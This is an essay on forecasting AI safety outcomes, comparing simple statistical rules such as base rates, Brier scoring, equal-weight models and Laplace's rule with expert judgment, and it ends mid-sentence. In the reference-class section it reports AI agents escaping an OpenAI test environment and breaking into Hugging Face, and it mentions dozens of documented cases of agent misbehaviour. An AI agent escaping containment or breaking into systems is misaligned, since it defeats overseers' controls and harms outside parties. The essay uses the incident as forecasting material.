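# Simple Statistical Rules Versus Expert Judgment in Predicting AI Safety Outcomes

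## Two ways to make a forecast, and how to score them

Forecasts about AI safety estimate, for example, how likely a company is to keep a safety promise, how many AI accidents a database will record in a year, or how likely a legislature is to pass an AI safety bill. A forecaster can make these estimates by applying a fixed rule to past cases or by weighing the evidence in their head. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, mostly in medicine, psychology and criminal justice. Both methods are hard to apply to AI because much of it has only a short history.

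The AI company Anthropic has publicly committed to "embedded evaluators", independent testers who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. One question to forecast is whether Anthropic will still have them, with that access, on December 31, 2027.

One way to answer is to check how often companies have kept other promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 leading AI companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines whether the companies kept them. A forecaster could divide the number of promises kept by the number made. If the share were 60% (an invented figure), the forecast for Anthropic would also be 60%, and the forecaster would need to know nothing else about Anthropic.

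An insider, someone with non-public knowledge of the company, would answer differently. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes that legislation should include them. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A reader who trusts this account might put the probability at 95%. Amodei presumably knows things no outsider does, such as which employees find the evaluators a nuisance, but he is also judging his own firm.

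### Rules and judgment

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the distinction between clinical and mechanical prediction its standard form in a 1954 book. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method, or expert judgment, as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. Mechanical prediction uses a formal procedure, such as an equation or a table, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The paper found expert judgment clearly ahead in only 8 of 136 studies.

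The two methods differ in how the forecaster combines the information. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) says explicitly that the source of the information doesn't matter. It describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated each slide on nine features, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature ratings had a modest one. The formula counts as mechanical prediction even though all its inputs were expert opinions.

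The same approach would work for the Anthropic question. People who know the industry could rate each commitment from 1 to 5 on how much it burdens the company and how easily outsiders can check it, and a rule could add up the ratings. A score like this, with weights chosen by hand and often all equal, is an improper linear model. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) points out that some expertise has already gone into choosing which variables to include. The distinction between a rule and expert judgment can also be unclear, because Dawes and colleagues admit that an overall impression might be an input or might already be an act of combining. If the only input were an insider's answer to "how likely is Anthropic to keep its word?", using the rule would amount to relying on expert judgment.

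Meehl wanted both methods to work from the same data, and in the Anthropic case they don't. Dawes and colleagues consider what follows when the expert has all the rule's data and more. If the expert still loses, that is strong evidence against the expert's way of combining facts. A win is harder to interpret, because the extra facts may fully explain it, and a rule that included them might have done as well or better. So if an insider beats a base rate on AI commitments, that shows the inside information was useful, but not yet that judgment was the best way to use it.

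*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) stresses two limits on Meehl's comparison. The comparison covers only questions with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and it judges forecasters only on their average over many cases. The Anthropic question has a yes-or-no outcome only if someone has written down what "in place" means. The White House commitments show how much such wording can matter. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, and the White House changed that wording in September, when eight more companies signed. A company could therefore stay within the text while doing something an onlooker would call a breach. Because the comparison depends on averages, it takes many forecasts, not just one about a single company's commitment, to show which method is better.

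Most of the rules used for AI are simpler than a formula with several inputs. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one, such as all the White House commitments, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. The no-change rule is the forecast that a quantity will stay the same, or that an event that has not happened will not happen. Trend extrapolation is the forecast that a quantity will keep growing at its recent rate. If a database recorded 200 incidents two years ago and 300 last year, the no-change rule gives 300 for this year and trend extrapolation gives 450. The benchmark for human judgment is often superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions.

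### The Brier score

The usual score for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions the modern version is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Brier's original formula added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's. Published scores may use either scale, so it helps to check which.

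Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but announces p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect to do best by announcing 100%.

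Suppose there are ten questions of the form "Will this company break this commitment next year?", and the answer to one of them turns out to be yes. A rule gives a probability of 10% every time. A confident expert gives 90% when she expects a breach and 10% when she doesn't, and she is right eight times out of ten.

| Forecaster | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: always 10% | 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.90 | 0.09 |
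| No-change rule: always 0% | 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Expert, 90% or 10%, right eight times | 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70 | 0.17 |
| The same expert, 100% or 0% | 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Cautious expert: 40% on the breach, 10% on the rest | 1 × 0.36 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.45 | 0.045 |

The expert gets eight out of ten right but still scores almost twice as badly as a rule that uses no information about individual companies. Being less confident would barely help her. If she is equally confident every time, the best score she can get with that record is 0.16, by forecasting 80% and 20%. The rule does better because breaches are rare in this set, so a forecast that leans towards "no" every time leans the right way nine times. The rule doesn't even need an accurate base rate, since always forecasting 20% would score 0.10 and always forecasting 30% would score 0.13.

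The cautious expert in the last row never puts the chance of a breach above 50%. She only suspects that one company is more likely than the others to have a breach, and that is enough to bring her Brier score down to half the rule's. Real knowledge improves the score, provided the forecaster doesn't overstate it. Brier thought that a forecaster who gave probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

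In this example, the Brier score doesn't depend on which two mistakes the confident expert made. She gets 0.17 whether she spotted the breach and raised two false alarms or missed it and raised one, though a regulator would care a great deal about the difference. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide to checking forecasts, makes the same point about fog at airports. When a miss has serious consequences, it can be right to forecast a rare event too often, but scores based on squared errors penalize this heavily. The example also has very few questions. If two of the ten events had happened and the expert had still been right eight times, the rule would have scored 0.17, the same as the expert.

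### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. One can check this by grouping forecasts into probability bands and counting how often the event happened in each. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones to some extent, but gave probabilities that were too high.

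Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In the example above, the rule that always gives 10% is perfectly calibrated, since one question in ten came true, but it does not help tell a reliable company from an unreliable one. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster sorts likelier cases from less likely ones. It equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sorting, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with. Stephan Kolassa works through a set of 64 forecasts, 30 of which came true. The penalty is 0.012, the credit 0.061 and the uncertainty 0.249, for a Brier score of 0.199. Giving the base rate, 30 in 64, every time would have scored 0.249. The forecaster beat that by about 0.05 through sorting, even though some of the calibration was odd, with two of the eight events given a 0% chance happening.

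People tend to leave out that comparison with the base rate. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how it entered meteorology. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results for 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

Finley's tornado warnings carried a lot of information, though a count of correct answers doesn't show this. When he forecast a tornado, one appeared 28 times in 100, compared with under 2% across all his forecasts. If his forecasts are read as flat statements of 100% or 0%, their Brier score is 0.034, against 0.018 for always saying "no tornado". If he had instead said 28% where he expected a tornado and a little under 1% elsewhere (figures available only in hindsight), he would have scored 0.015 and beaten that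 rule.

A skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse. Measured against the 10% rule, the confident expert has a skill score of about −0.9 and the cautious one has 0.5. WMO lists the usual baselines as the long-run average and no change from the latest observation, both of which tend to be harder to beat than random guessing. It also warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. This matters for AI safety because many of the questions people care about concern rare events. If 2% of the events on a list happen, a person who says 2% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent but is no evidence of insight.

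A forecaster can still beat a simple baseline. In Brier's own example of ten real rain forecasts, the forecaster scored about 0.10 on the modern scale, while the best constant forecast scored 0.21. Comparing the two shows how much of a good score comes from the forecaster's skill.

### What there is to forecast

The safety outcomes are company conduct, incidents and legislation. Company conduct includes questions like the one about Anthropic's evaluators. Incidents are recorded harms or near-harms involving AI. Incident forecasts are usually counts, so the natural measure is how far the forecast was from the true number, but the Brier score also works if the question is whether the count will pass some threshold. Legislation means whether a given bill becomes law. Amodei, for instance, outlines a possible US law with five principles, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and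 speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

Safety forecasts rely on capability forecasts, which predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Whether a speed limit on self-improvement ever constrains anyone depends on how soon models come near it. The White House commitments applied only to models above a certain level of power, so the number of occasions to keep or break them depended on how fast the technology advanced. Capability forecasts also have a much longer record. Each new model release can produce a new result on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and researchers have scored forecasts of such results far more often than forecasts of promises, accidents or laws.

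## What comparisons in other fields found, and why simple rules do well

The earliest comparison Meehl found between a rule and experts was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. As Recht describes it, Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

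Burgess then compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists called a man unlikely to violate parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time. When they called him likely to, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. With a cutoff of ten factors, the score was right 86% of the time when it classed a man as unlikely to violate parole and 51% of the time when it classed him as likely to. It roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, even though it classified every man and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

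Meehl's 1954 book reviewed this study and about a dozen others, and found that the formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the experts had done better. Dawes writes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that Lewis Goldberg, another psychologist, soon disputed that result.

Most of these studies report a correlation between forecast and outcome, where 0 means the forecast carries no information and 1 means a perfect match. The correlations are usually low for both experts and rules. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, in which interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and the board followed their recommendation in all but one case. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted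 who would fail; the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules did better, but its correlation was still weak, at 0.22.

The study only followed people the board had released. If the interviewers had correctly kept the worst risks in prison, their ratings would look less useful among everyone else. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics need a new excuse of this kind for every study. In this study, the selection could also have had only a limited effect, since the board granted parole in 85% of cases.

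### How often the two methods tied

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the 136 comparisons mentioned earlier, all on human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's account, it was ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, and the two methods were closer than that in 48%. A second meta-analysis, published by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods were more accurate in 52% of them, experts were more accurate in 10%, and the two were about even in 38%.

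So "experts rarely beat formulas" is a more accurate summary than "formulas beat experts," which is a little too strong. When the two perform equally well, the formula is still the better choice if saving expert time matters, because it takes almost no expert time to use once someone has written it down.

Several of the exceptions come from medicine. In one study that Dawes and colleagues cite, a critical care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so he had information the score lacked. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than such judgments did.

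### Replacing experts with models of themselves

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a forecaster could improve on an expert without any data on outcomes. He used a task that Meehl had set for 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 personality-test scores per patient. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed it depended on the pattern across the scores, which simple addition would not capture.

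For each of the 29 psychologists, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from the 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses. When he checked both against those diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. The formulas were still more accurate 72% of the time when he built them from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, so their advantage wasn't just a result of fitting and testing on the same patients.

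The gains were small, though. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse. The best single psychologist reached 0.39. A formula that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, close to the 0.46 that the best possible weights gave on the same data.

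Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Robert Libby in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and statistical models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg rescaled some heavily skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were based on. This disagreement matters less because ranking the firms by a single number, the ratio of assets to liabilities, got 80% right, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

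### Equal and random weights

Goldberg's result suggests that the model preserves an expert's knowledge while removing the expert's inconsistency. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested that idea by building models in which they chose only whether each predictor should count for or against the outcome, and drew the size of its weight at random. They made 10,000 such models for each task, and also tried equal weights. The table gives the average correlations between the predictions and the outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

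| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

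Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. The judges' sense of how much each predictor mattered therefore added little or nothing to accuracy. They did know which predictors to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right predictors, after which a forecaster only has to add them up.

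The admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row is based on only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The gap in that row could therefore be partly luck, while the rows for grades are more reliable.

Fitted weights beat equal weights only on the psychiatric task, which had 861 patients for 11 predictors. The grades task had 90 students for 10 predictors. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a forecaster needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights predict better than equal weights. AI safety datasets will often have fewer cases per predictor than that.

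An improper linear model can be very simple. Dawes tried to predict how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy ones did. In two later samples, the difference correlated with self-reported happiness at 0.40 and 0.81. The higher figure comes from a study that asked couples about their happiness after they had kept their tallies, which may have influenced some of their answers.

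### Politics and social change

Critics told Dawes that grades and diagnoses were short-term and unimportant, and that experts might do better on more important questions about the distant future. He replied that nobody had given a reason to expect this. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested a similar claim. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes: more of something, less of it, or no change.

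On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. They did worse than simple rules that projected the base rate or the recent rate of change, and worse still than more elaborate statistical models. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields. Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas (his "foxes") outscored those who explained everything with one big idea (his "hedgehogs"), but no group clearly beat the simple rules.

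In 2023, Igor Grossmann and colleagues published a similar test of social scientists, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Teams received past data on matters such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each month of the following year. The first round had 86 teams, and 120 took part in a second round six months later. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the historical mean, a no-change rule, a straight line through past data, or the averaged guesses of 802 members of the public. The teams that did better tended to use simpler models, rely on earlier data and know the subject they were forecasting.

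The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, gives the most encouraging evidence for human forecasters. It competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, with thousands of volunteers answering geopolitical questions that mostly resolved within a year. The project named roughly the top 2% superforecasters each year. Their scores mostly didn't fall back towards the average the next year, which suggests that they hadn't merely been lucky.

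The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of under an hour, which taught them to look for comparable past cases and start from the base rate. Their Brier scores were about 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The course also covered other techniques, such as averaging several estimates, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to base rates. The project mostly compared people with other people. It showed that some forecasters are much better than others, but the average expert could still be less accurate than an extrapolation rule. It also provides little evidence about forecasting AI, whose progress superforecasters have tended to underestimate.

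### Consistency

Part of the explanation is that a rule gives the same answer every time and a person doesn't. Goldberg used an equation that splits an expert's accuracy into parts:

Expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome. Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the expert's ratings, and it falls below 1 when the expert is inconsistent or combines information in a way a linear formula can't capture. G is how closely the predictions of those two formulas agree. C measures whether the expert's departures from the formula for their ratings help predict what the best formula misses. The model of the expert has no such departures, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

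For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which multiply to the model's 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so departing from a fixed formula cost the psychologist about 0.07. C was 0.08, and the second half of the equation gives back about 0.05. The psychologists did have some intuition that addition couldn't capture, but not enough to pay for their inconsistency. (The averages don't multiply out exactly, which is why this comes to slightly more than 0.28.)

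A model of a judge can also do worse than the judge. In one of the seven hospitals and clinics that supplied the patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the model 0.13. Averaging many people's judgments also removes most of the inconsistency, which explains why modeling Goldberg's group of 29 did not improve on the group's own predictions.

### Weak predictors

People also tend to give weak evidence too much weight. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average (better than about 98% of people) should get a forecast of only 0.6 standard deviations above average, because the test doesn't capture most of what determines performance. People tend to make forecasts nearly as extreme as the test score. A fitted formula automatically shrinks the forecast toward the average. Forecasting the base rate ignores the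 evidence entirely, which can be a smaller mistake than overreacting to it.

Combining several weak predictors is harder still. Dawes asks how a committee should compare an applicant with an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to another with 680 and 3.7. Without knowing how widely each number varies among applicants, or how well it predicts success, the committee has to guess how many test points a difference in grades is worth, and it may guess differently for the next pair.

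Much of what decides an outcome can't be known in advance. Dawes and colleagues give the example of the old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first days out of jail. A dean was once told that a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later success, and the admissions committee's had 0.2. The dean wrote back, "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in success and the committee for 4%. Dawes thought the dean was assuming that somebody could predict the other 84%.

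### Why the weights matter so little

The score for AI companies' commitments can serve as an example. Suppose people rate each commitment on three things: how easily outsiders can check it, how little it costs the company and how precisely it is worded. Each rating first needs converting to a common scale, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the ratings have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with whether companies keep their commitments, and 0.3 with each other. (All these figures are invented.)

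Dawes gives a formula for how well an equally weighted sum predicts the outcome. With M predictors whose average correlation with each other is r̄, it is:

Accuracy of equal weights = (sum of the predictors' correlations with the outcome) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

With equal weights, the correlation with the outcome in this example is 0.9 / √(3 + 6 × 0.3) = 0.41. The best possible weights, which regression would find with unlimited data, are 0.33, 0.19 and 0.04, and they give a correlation of 0.44. Equal weighting therefore lowers the correlation by only 0.03, even though the best weights give the first rating more than seven times the weight of the third.

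The loss is small because the two sets of weights produce similar scores. A score's accuracy equals the best score's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between the two, which is 0.92 here. Positive correlations between predictors help keep the scores similar, because a commitment that rates well on one predictor tends to rate well on the others, so its score depends less on the weights. Dawes gives the example of two scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the scores have a correlation of 0.80. This rises to 0.93 if X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 0.50 if they have a correlation of −0.5.

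In practice nobody has unlimited data. With 30 past commitments, each fitted weight would typically miss its true value by about 0.19, so the weights on the second and third ratings could easily come out negative. A standard approximation, which assumes roughly bell-shaped data, puts the squared correlation on new cases at (ρ⁴ + ρ²s²) / (ρ² + ks²), where ρ is the best possible correlation, k is the number of predictors, n is the number of past cases and s² is (1 − ρ²) / (n − k − 2). For this example it gives:

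| Past commitments used for fitting | Fitted weights, on new cases | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The two methods break even at about 50 cases, or 17 per predictor, which agrees with Dawes's rule of thumb.

Giving a predictor's weight the wrong sign reduces accuracy more than giving it the wrong size. If the person building the score thought that precise wording made a commitment less likely to last, and subtracted that rating, the correlation would fall from 0.41 to 0.32. The choice of weights would also matter a good deal more than it does here if commitments that rated well on one predictor tended to rate badly on another. For example, the commitments that outsiders can check most easily might well be the ones that cost companies most.

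### How the scoring favors rules

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. He groups cases whose recorded data are identical. Suppose 40 commitments have the same ratings and companies kept 32 of them. Anyone working only from the ratings has to treat the 40 alike, and the forecast with the best average Brier score is 80%, the share that companies kept, which scores 0.16. An expert who says 70% for half of them and 90% for the rest, with no ability to tell them apart, can expect to score 0.17. The same reasoning applies to every group, so the best possible forecaster is a table of each group's rate. A different scoring rule can change the best forecast for a group, but that forecast will still depend only on the group's rate.

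Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that the choice of metric determines which procedure is best. Experts may be good at things the metric doesn't measure, such as answering open-ended questions and considering each person's interests.

Recht's argument explains only part of the evidence, though. It shows that no forecaster can beat a table of the true rates, but a real forecaster has only past rates, and Recht says that if new cases are completely unlike old ones, "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck". He notes that rules become outdated, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well. His argument also doesn't explain why experts lose to formulas with random weights, which are far from the best rule, or why they lose even when they know more than the formula does. Explaining those results still requires the experts' inconsistency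 and misuse of weak evidence. When an expert spots an exception, such as a keen moviegoer with a broken leg, Meehl's answer was to keep score of those predictions too.

### When intuition can be trusted

Some experts do have good intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how firefighters make quick decisions, explored their disagreements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and agreed that such intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and the expert must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Firefighters and nurses often work under both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold,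 because people can feel just as sure without them.

Forecasters of AI safety outcomes mostly lack the second condition. Someone who predicts that a company will keep a promise through 2027 waits more than a year for one piece of feedback, and by then the company, its models and its competitors may all have changed. So when a question turns out to be unsuitable for a rule, that isn't a reason to trust an expert's gut feeling about it either. Kahneman and Klein list conditions for using a formula too, including a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and circumstances that won't soon make the formula obsolete. For a question about AI safety, these and the results above suggest checking the following:

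- Are there repeated cases? A single promise by a single company isn't enough, but many promises by many companies might be. With fewer than about 15 cases per predictor, equal weights are safer than fitted ones, and with only a handful of cases a base rate is about as much as the data can support.
- Did anyone record the predictors before the outcome was known? A person who rates how costly a promise was after watching the company break it will probably rate it as costlier.
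- Is the outcome clear enough that two strangers reading the same public record would agree on whether it happened?
- Are the conditions behind the past cases still in place? A rule built on voluntary promises may not survive a law that makes them compulsory.

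## Choosing past cases to compare with when AI has few precedents

A forecaster who wants a base rate has to decide which past cases to count, and in AI there are often few or none. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Suppose someone had asked in late June how likely it was that, within a year, an AI company's agents would break into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

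The number of precedents depends on how the forecaster classifies the incident. Ordinary computer break-ins are countless. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. But before this incident, nobody had publicly reported an AI company's agents breaking into another company.

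Any single event belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics, but a narrower class has fewer cases. If companies kept 60 out of 100 promises, the standard error of that 60% is about 5 percentage points. If only the ten most similar promises count, it is about 15 points. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that nobody can avoid the problem by defining probability differently. Someone who thinks of a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case to base it on.

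Having many cases makes it easier to choose a reference class. If two models use different classes and disagree about thousands of loan applicants, the applicants' later repayments will show where at least one model is wrong. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Many questions about AI safety concern individual cases.

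### Reference class forecasting

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members' guesses of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum specialist how similar teams had done. The specialist said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, which he had known when he made his own guess. The team ended up taking eight years to finish the curriculum.

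Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a business scholar, later called the team's guesses the "inside view", because they started from the details of the project, and the comparison with other teams the "outside view". Their method starts from the outcomes in a reference class and then adjusts for the particular case, shrinking the adjustment as for any weak predictor:

Forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

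Here r is the correlation between past intuitive estimates and actual outcomes. Suppose rail projects go 40% over budget on average, and planners expect theirs to go over by 10%. If r is 0.3, the forecast is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40), or 31%.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the idea into a procedure for setting construction budgets. One of its first official uses was in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated the cost at £255 million, or £320 million with a reserve. Of 46 earlier rail projects, half had exceeded their estimates by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. That implied a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The tram opened in 2014, on a route that combined parts of two planned lines, and cost £776 million. The comparison with earlier projects had correctly suggested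 a higher budget, but the final cost was still nearly twice the £400 million figure.

Construction suits this method because governments have built hundreds of railways, roads and bridges and recorded each one's budget and actual cost. Flyvbjerg found that cost overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, so old projects were still useful for predicting new ones. By contrast, AI companies have had agents capable of serious hacking for only a short time, and the agents change every few months.

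### A rule for events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, the base rate and the no-change rule both give 0%, which is too confident when the record is short. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised an alternative in the 18th century and illustrated it by asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance p in every period and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any evidence is seen.

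For a given p, the chance of n periods without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m periods without it is 1/(n + m + 1). So if n periods have already passed without the event, the chance that the next m will too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and the remaining probability is:

Chance of at least one event in the next m periods = m / (n + m + 1)

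For the question about AI agents, m is 12 months. The value of n depends on when the forecaster starts counting.

| Start of the count | Months without a break-in (n) | Chance in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1956, when AI research got its name | 840 | 1% |
| September 2012, when deep learning first won a major image-recognition contest | 166 | 7% |
| November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 43 | 21% |
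| January 2025, around when companies began selling general-purpose agents | 18 | 39% |

All four forecasts use the same fact, that no such break-in was on record, and differ only in the start date. Changing the unit of time matters much less. The forecast that starts from the release of ChatGPT is 22% when time is counted in days and 18% when it is counted in years.

Forecasters have a good reason to start counting late. In 2013 no AI system could have broken into another company by itself, so a quiet month in 2013 is hardly evidence about 2026. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. A forecaster could start with the latest generation of models, count three quiet months and get a forecast of 75%.

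The outcome also doesn't settle which start date was right. The 21% forecast scored better than the 7% forecast on this one question (Brier scores of 0.62 and 0.87), but we are examining this event because it happened. A fair test would include all the unprecedented AI incidents that someone could have asked about in June 2026 but that never occurred, and the lower forecasts would score better on those.

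If the event has happened once in n periods, the same assumptions give a chance of 1 − n(n + 1)/((n + m)(n + m + 1)) that it will happen again in the next m. That one event raises the forecast for the following year from 21% to 38% when counting from ChatGPT's release, and from 7% to 13% when counting from 2012. The forecast roughly doubles in both cases, but the later start date still gives a forecast about three times as high.

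### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) faced the same difficulty in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* when estimating how likely developers were to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With 64 years of failure counted from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI in the following 16 years. Starting the count in 2000 raises the chance to 43%, and starting it in 1800 lowers it to 7%.

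Davidson traced the problem to the probability the rule gives before any evidence comes in. With n = 0 and m = 1 it gives 50%, so someone using it in 1956 would have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted in months, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have believed these figures. Because the starting probability is far too high and only the years of failure bring it down, the forecast depends heavily on how many of those years the forecaster counts.

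His solution is to choose a more sensible probability for the first trial. If that probability is 1/N and the rest of Laplace's reasoning stays the same, the formula becomes:

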